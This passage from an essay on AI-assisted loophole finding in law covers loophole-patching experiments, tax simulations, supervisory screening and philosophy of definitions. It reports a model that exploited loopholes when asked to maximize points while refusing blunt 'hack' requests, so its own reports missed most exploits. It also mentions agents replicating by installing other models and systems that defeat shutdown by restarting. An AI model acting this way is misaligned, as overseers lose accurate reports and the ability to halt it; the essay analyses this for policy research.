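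The model's refusals likewise depended on the wording of the request. It often refused when bluntly asked to hack a system and find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked to maximize points, even though the plans it then wrote used the same kinds of loophole. Someone who relied on the model to report its own exploits would miss most of them.

### Why the patches never caught up

If each round closes the loopholes it finds, the search should eventually run out of them. Liu and colleagues tested this by extending five of the real-world cases from 10 rounds to 100.

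| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Real amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Scores generally peaked and then fell, but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches banned the particular way a plan had earned its points but left the underlying mechanism alone, so the next plan reused the mechanism and described it in the patch's language. For example, if a patch bans opening more than two credit cards a month to collect sign-up bonuses, a plan to open exactly two every month complies and still collects bonuses the bank meant for lasting customers. The privacy researchers who repaired k-anonymity made more progress because they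 changed what the definition measured instead of banning one bad table after another.

Heavier penalties didn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones.

The process failed to converge, but that is less alarming than an endless race between loopholes and patches would be. In the last round, about one in six plans passed in the airline case, and none passed in the other four cases. Later loopholes were also usually worth fewer points, and a regulator might accept rules that are merely tedious to get around. The experiment didn't measure whether the 58 patches also forbid harmless things that honest people do. A language model wrote all the patches, and a human drafter who asked why each plan worked might have needed far fewer, though nobody has run that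 comparison.

### Turning tax law into code

A computer could check a loophole exactly if the law were a program. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, tried this with some American, European and Bermudan rules on companies and taxes. Their simulated company starts in the United States with one patent and earns fixed amounts in four countries. It can set up subsidiaries and license the patent to them or transfer it. A program explores thousands of sequences of these moves and calculates the tax on each.

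Profits after tax fell into distinct steps among the plans that reach every market, even though those plans all earn the same revenue. This suggested that some plans were using something the others weren't. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions about five to thirty times as often as the other groups. A second program then described the structure the profitable plans shared, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it onward. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used for about two decades to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

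The method treats any unexplained difference in tax as a warning sign, so it doesn't need a list of known loopholes. But the researchers already knew the scheme when they chose the countries, laws and moves. The experiment shows that a program can find a loophole once someone has coded all its elements. Fratrič and colleagues call translating legal text into code the main bottleneck, because the language models they tried were not good enough at it.

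Code is also more reliable than a model reading the text on its own. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods, and argues that finding such faults reliably requires formal rules and a logic program.

Newer models have eased the bottleneck. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate American tax forms and their instructions into code, ran the code on sample returns and sent each line that came out wrong back for repair. GPT-6 produced more than 10,000 lines of code that got every figure right on 51 new returns. Without code, GPT-6 got at most 66% of returns right, even with web search. GPT-6 also reached 100% with an ordinary debugging method, so the special repair procedure mattered more for older models,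 raising GPT-5.5 from 17.5% to 95%.

Tax forms are the easy part of tax law for this purpose. Before anyone fills in a form, someone has to decide whether a payment was a dividend or a loan, and many loopholes depend on that decision. Han and colleagues chose forms partly because forms need much less interpretation than statutes. Their code only calculates the tax, but a program like Fratrič and colleagues' could search code of this quality for ways to avoid tax.

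### Comparing a contract with the rule behind it

Supervisors have begun to test a more modest use. In August 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a procedure for checking bonds that are meant to take losses when a bank is failing. Capital rules specify when that must happen, but each bank writes its own terms in a prospectus. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro the rules and the prospectus and asked it to list every place where the prospectus narrows, expands, omits, contradicts or blurs a requirement.

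The same prompt can produce different answers, so each comparison was run five times. For ten large European banks, the runs returned 576 findings, or 193 after duplicates were merged. Of these, 56 appeared in only one run, while the 79 that appeared in at least four went to the top of the list for experts. Repetition is a sensible way to filter out one-off errors, but it doesn't filter out a mistake that the model makes in every run.

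They then tried the procedure on two older cases where the wording had mattered. Swiss rules required a bank's bonds to take losses, at the latest, before the bank received public support. Credit Suisse's prospectus counted only support that improved its capital. In March 2023 the bank received emergency cash, and the regulator wiped out bonds worth 16.5 billion Swiss francs. The bondholders' legal challenge is ongoing. The model flagged the narrower wording in all five runs. It also caught a 2013 bond from India's Yes Bank that made shareholders take losses first. That term matched the rules when the bank issued the bond, but not after the central bank changed them in 2015.

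The model might have remembered both cases, even with the names removed. In the *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, Perez-Cruz and colleagues checked for this by rewriting the prospectus to agree with the rule and running the comparison again. They then restored the prospectus and rewrote the rule instead. The finding disappeared each time, so it depended on the text. SocioHack has no equally direct check on memory.

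The list's usefulness is not yet known. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say experts still have to establish how many of the top findings matter and how many important differences the procedure misses. The procedure also takes the rule as given. If the rule has a loophole and the prospectus copies it faithfully, the procedure finds no difference to report.

### Which kind of test is most informative?

The studies differ mainly in how they decide that a model has found something.

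| Design | What counts as a find | What success shows | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove real amendments (Liu and colleagues) | The plan matches a later amendment | The model can reach gaps that mattered in practice | The model may remember them |
| Plant a flaw (Sadler and Sherburn) | The answer names the planted flaw | The model can find a flaw nobody has written about | Other real flaws score nothing |
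| Ask for a new scheme (Blair-Stanek and colleagues) | An expert says it works | The model can invent a loophole | Expert time limits the number of tests |
| Simulate coded law (Fratrič and colleagues) | Equivalent plans pay very different tax | The coded rules contain an advantage | It sees only what someone has coded |
| Compare two texts (Perez-Cruz and colleagues) | A difference recurs across runs | One text departs from the other | Faults that both texts share |

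A legislature would most like to know how many loopholes remain after the search. Planting flaws is the only method that comes close to measuring this, because the tester knows how many there were to find. If a model catches nine of ten planted flaws, it has probably caught most of the accidental ones that resemble them. But lawyers who plant flaws may not make the same mistakes as rushed drafters.

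### Searching the rules for AI

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a search for loopholes in the rules written for AI. It tests OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers had three models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve their company's computing costs. Twelve models answered each request, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed, on the theory that models disagree where their instructions are unclear.

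The results supported the theory fairly well. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, though one of the judges, o3, was also among the five. Where the five models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found all five answers non-compliant in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Many of these cases exposed principles that contradict each other or can be read in more than one way. But if one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. Pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, so the number of faults depends heavily on how one counts the votes.

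Disagreement among models is a good sign that a definition's wording is vague or conflicting, but it is less useful for finding counterexamples. A case can fit a definition so plainly that every model classifies it the same way, yet still defeat the definition's purpose. For example, nobody would dispute that a system with an unconnected off switch has a switch, even though the switch can't turn the system off.

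No published experiment seems to have used an AI system to search an AI statute, or a definition such as "autonomous replication", for counterexamples. *Red Teaming AI Policy* relied on people to search. The BIS procedure would be easy to try on New York City's hiring law by having a model compare the statute with the rule the city wrote to explain it. A competent model should report that giving a score "more weight" than any other criterion is narrower than using it to "substantially assist" a decision. To rule out memory, the tester could edit the rule to match the statute and check whether the model still reports a difference.

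## When should a counterexample be set aside?

A patient searcher can find a counterexample to almost any definition, so a regulator who revised the wording every time would never finish. Each revision also makes more work for honest companies, which have to read it, follow it and sometimes redesign safe products. Regulators therefore need a sensible way to choose which counterexamples to set aside.

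### Definitions that nobody can complete

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think that the search for counterexamples has no natural end. He argued that most words for things we observe have "open texture", meaning that neither the facts nor the established use of the word would settle every case that could turn up. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss his example of someone who finds a creature in the next room that looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties.

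Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can remove vagueness with a more exact rule, for instance by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 meters. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know in advance where the gap will appear. The word "mother" seemed clear until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, a second to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

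Strictly, this argument implies that there will be undecided cases, not counterexamples, but a drafter who decides those cases can easily get them wrong. For example, a statute that defines a mother as the woman who gives birth clearly makes a surrogate the mother, but she is the wrong woman if the statute is about inherited disease.

Open texture is a poor reason to give up on definitions. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people can deal with an unexpected case when it arises. They can decide it one way or the other, let the word have two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Deciding every possible case in advance is hard and, in their view, not particularly helpful. But legislatures are slower than ordinary speakers, and a company can profit from a gap while they deliberate. A counterexample like the giant cat can therefore be set aside until it arises, but a gap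 that somebody would pay to use often has to be closed in advance.

The idea also helps a searcher decide where to look, because open texture often shows up when something people took for granted turns out to be false. The definitions of "autonomous replication" depended on the assumption that the next machine would run the same model as the last one, and they failed when agents installed a different model.

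Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Regulators need to separate them too. If inspectors can't tell whether hidden copies of a system are running, they need better evidence, which rewording the definition won't provide.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the opposite vice, protecting a statement by redefining its words whenever a counterexample appears. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is set in an imaginary classroom where pupils are studying polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils guess that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron, and their teacher offers a proof.

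One pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls the hollow cube a "monster" and says it isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid and the hollow cube has two separate surfaces. The first pupil responds with two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give 3. Delta then adds the requirement that exactly two faces meet at every edge. Exasperated, the first pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2. That definition would rule out every counterexample, but it would also make the formula uninformative.

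Lakatos called Delta's method "monster-barring". The teacher in his dialogue prefers to go back to the proof and find out which step fails. The first step of the proof is to imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow cube, so the proof depended on an unstated assumption that it works for every polyhedron. The teacher turns this assumption into a condition, and the formula now applies only to polyhedra that flatten after losing a face. That condition excludes both the hollow cube and the joined pyramids, and it explains why the formula failed for them.

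The pupil who thought of the hollow cube then finds a counterexample to the repaired statement by putting a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face. This solid does flatten, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Its top face is now a ring, and a later step of the proof assumes that a line drawn across a face always cuts it in two. A single cut from the inside of a ring to the outside leaves it in one piece, so the teacher adds a second condition that excludes ring-shaped faces. A more cautious pupil had proposed keeping only convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That would have been safer, but it would have excluded many solids that obey the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that something very like the "refuted" statement often survives its refutation in an improved form.

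A legal definition has no proof behind it, but its drafters had some reason to think that anything that met it would be dangerous. A computer virus with a language model packed inside meets the literal definition of self-replication. Answering that a virus "isn't really AI" is monster-barring, because it narrows the term to exclude the counterexample. It is more useful to ask why self-replication by AI seemed dangerous. The drafters had assumed that the model would work out how to spread, and adding that assumption to the text can repair the definition.

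Lawmakers can exclude a counterexample from a definition with less harm than mathematicians can. The American directive on autonomous weapons exempts land mines, and a park that bans vehicles can exempt one memorial truck without a theory of what counts as a vehicle. Such exclusions do harm when the excluded case has the feature that the rule is about. For example, a company whose agent has installed a successor on somebody else's server has a strong incentive to say that this isn't really replication.

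### A contrived flaw in cryptography

Cryptographers have argued since the 1990s about how much a contrived counterexample should count. Their dispute concerns hash functions, which turn any data into a short string that looks random. To prove that a scheme is secure, designers often pretend that its hash function is a "random oracle", an imaginary box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. They then replace the box with a real hash function and assume that the scheme is still secure.

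Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, built schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real hash function replaces it. In outline, one of them signs messages normally unless the message is the code of a program whose output, when run on that code, matches the oracle's output for the same code. If they match, the scheme reveals its secret key. With a random oracle that gives 256-bit outputs, a given program has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so the scheme is safe. But a real hash function is itself a program with public code. An attacker can submit that code as the message, and the outputs will match, revealing the key. Choosing a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit its code instead.

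Nobody would design a signature scheme like this for use, and Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural". They showed that someone could add a similar trapdoor to practically any scheme without making it less secure in the idealized model, though they didn't claim that any published scheme had the flaw.

The three disagreed so much about what their result implied that they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti thought the model was a bad abstraction, because a proof in it shows so little about the real scheme. He added that such proofs lose one of the main benefits of modern cryptography, which is that breaking a scheme with a security proof normally means solving a famous hard problem. An attack that exploits the real hash function needn't solve that problem. Goldreich would keep the model only as a sanity check, which can rule out bad schemes but can't establish that a scheme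 is secure. Halevi called it a very useful "engineering tool". He wanted standards to use schemes with such proofs rather than schemes with none, because the proofs eliminate a broad class of attacks.

Practitioners mostly behaved as Halevi recommended. In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued that there was no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicated a real-world weakness. They also gave examples of designers who, in avoiding random oracles, introduced weaknesses that the original schemes didn't have.

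Later counterexamples were less contrived. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked the Fiat–Shamir method, which people use to prove that a computer ran a program correctly. Such proofs originally required a checker to ask random questions after the prover had committed to its answers. Fiat–Shamir uses a hash of the commitment to produce the questions, so no checker has to be present. The researchers wrote a program that calculates the hash itself and can therefore anticipate the questions. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reported that the attack made a commercially available proof system certify false statements.

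*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) describes the earlier examples as protocols designed to fail and the 2025 targets as natural. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Schneier still found the situations "highly contrived" and didn't expect a practical break. But the cryptographer Eylon Yogev told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

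Much of this dispute comes from confusing two claims. "A proof in the model guarantees a secure scheme" is a claim about every scheme, so one absurd scheme refutes it. "Designers should use the model" is advice, and an absurd scheme is weak evidence against it when the alternatives also have flaws. Practitioners therefore had good reason to keep using the model after 1998. But the same idea eventually led to a more realistic attack, so whoever sets a counterexample aside should record it and revisit it later.

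### A practical test

A regulator can decide whether to repair a gap by comparing what the repair would save with what it would cost. A repair is worth making if, over a year,

expected cases × harm per case × share of the harm that the repair prevents > cost to honest parties.

The downside of rewording the definition includes any safe systems that the new wording would wrongly exclude. The formula omits how much people gain by using the gap, but that gain largely determines the number of cases. Past frequency is a fair guide to that number unless someone gains from the gap, in which case the number will grow for as long as they keep gaining. David Weisbach makes this point about rare transactions that save tax.

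Suppose 2,000 suppliers sell systems under a rule that a system must halt within a second of someone pressing its switch. In the far-fetched case, an earthquake cuts off the room with the switch just as the system malfunctions. The system still meets the rule because the switch works, but nobody can reach the switch. Requiring a second switch at another site could repair the rule. In the profitable case, suppliers sell systems that halt on command and restart themselves a second later. Requiring a halted system to stay halted until an operator restarts it repairs the rule. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

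| | Earthquake cuts off the switch | System restarts itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the supplier | None | $180,000 a year |
| Expected cases a year | 0.001 | 40 |
| Harm per case | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Share of harm prevented | 100% | 80% |
| Harm prevented a year | $10,000 | $16 million |
| Cost to honest suppliers a year | $1 million | $2 million |
| Decision | Set aside | Repair |

The second switch would be worth adding only if the earthquake were at least a hundred times more likely. The self-restarting system passes, and would still pass if the harm were only a quarter as large. An official who has seen only two suppliers do it should still plan for many more, because their competitors will notice the extra sales.

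A repair can fail the test even when the gap it closes is serious. Suppose the only available repair also banned backup machines and cost hospitals $30 million a year. The regulator should reject that repair, but $16 million of preventable harm is a good reason to look for cheaper wording.

The test works badly for catastrophes. If a case could do $10 trillion of damage, a one-in-a-million chance each year is an expected loss of $10 million a year, so anyone can justify almost any repair by imagining a bigger disaster. It helps to insist on a story whose steps other people can check. When Paul Christiano filled in the details of his own stories, he found that one was impossible. A regulator can also start with a cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report early signs of the problem.

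By this test, cryptography practitioners had good reason to set the counterexample aside in 1998, when nobody stood to gain from deploying a scheme that gives away its own key. Doing so is harder to justify now that blockchains rely on Fiat–Shamir proofs to protect money.

### Should people publish the loopholes they find?

Someone who finds a loophole in a law already in force has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it lets others check that it works and pressures officials to close it, but also reveals it to companies that had missed it. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends mainly on how many companies already know and how fast officials can act.

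Suppose 30 companies are using a loophole that officials would otherwise take four years to notice. If nobody publishes it, those companies will use it for a total of 120 company-years. If publishing it attracts 20 more companies but leads to a repair within a year, the total is 50, so publishing is better. But if no company would have found the loophole in those four years, publishing it causes 20 company-years of use that would not otherwise have happened. These numbers are also only illustrative, but they suggest that publishing does the most good when the loophole is already widely known among expensive advisers.

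Security researchers compromise by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later. Auditors did this when they found a flaw that let cheats forge proofs in some Fiat–Shamir software, and the developers fixed it. This approach can't always be used for laws, because a software company may release an update within days, while a legislature can take years to act. The usual publication deadline of about 90 days would often pass with the loophole still open. A deadline makes more sense for an agency that can change its own guidance or thresholds.

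Deciding whether to publish a loophole is easier while the law is still a draft. Nobody can use a loophole in a bill that isn't in force, so the finder should normally publish it at once, unless the bill is meant to close a loophole that people can still use.

### Does AI help regulators or the companies they regulate?

AI makes legal loopholes cheaper to find, so smaller ones become worth using. A loophole that saves a small firm $30,000 isn't worth $50,000 in legal fees, but it is worth $500 of advice from a language model. Large parts of the law have worked partly because few people could afford to look for ways around them.

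Regulators have some strong advantages they can choose to use. They control the timetable, so they can spend six months searching a draft for gaps with the best available model before any company sees the text. They also control the tests a company has to pass. A licensing system, for example, forbids an activity unless the regulator has approved it, so a company has less to gain from finding a gap in the rules. A rich government can pay for more computing power than most companies can, and might get the strongest models first. AI could also make vague standards more predictable if companies could ask a model how a judge would probably rule, though people might reasonably object to letting a model's predictions have the force of law.

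Private companies move faster because they can adopt a new model without a procurement process. They can also redesign a product in secret, while the law they are trying to avoid is public. If drafters search a bill for gaps with the best model of early 2027, companies may have a better one when the bill takes effect three months later, and they need to find only one serious gap that the drafters missed. Standards don't fully solve this, because a hundred companies could each bring a plausible new argument, and a court would have to consider every one while the companies carried on. AI developers have a further advantage because the product being regulated can also do the legal work.

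The claim that a company needs to succeed only once is most convincing when the harm is permanent. A firm that escapes a reporting duty benefits only until the rule is amended, and an anti-avoidance rule can sometimes recover the tax that a scheme avoided. But if a developer uses a loophole to release the weights of a dangerous model, no amendment will get them back. Licensing and long private searches are expensive for everyone, so regulators have most reason to use them for activities that can't be undone.

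Companies can use their advantages today, while most of the regulators' advantages depend on new powers, budgets or drafting habits. If legislatures don't change how they work, AI will probably favor the companies. Repeated patching alone is unlikely to offset this, since the patches in the SocioHack simulations never caught up with new loopholes. An agency would do better if it searched its rules for loopholes again whenever a stronger model appeared, and could amend those rules without waiting for the legislature.
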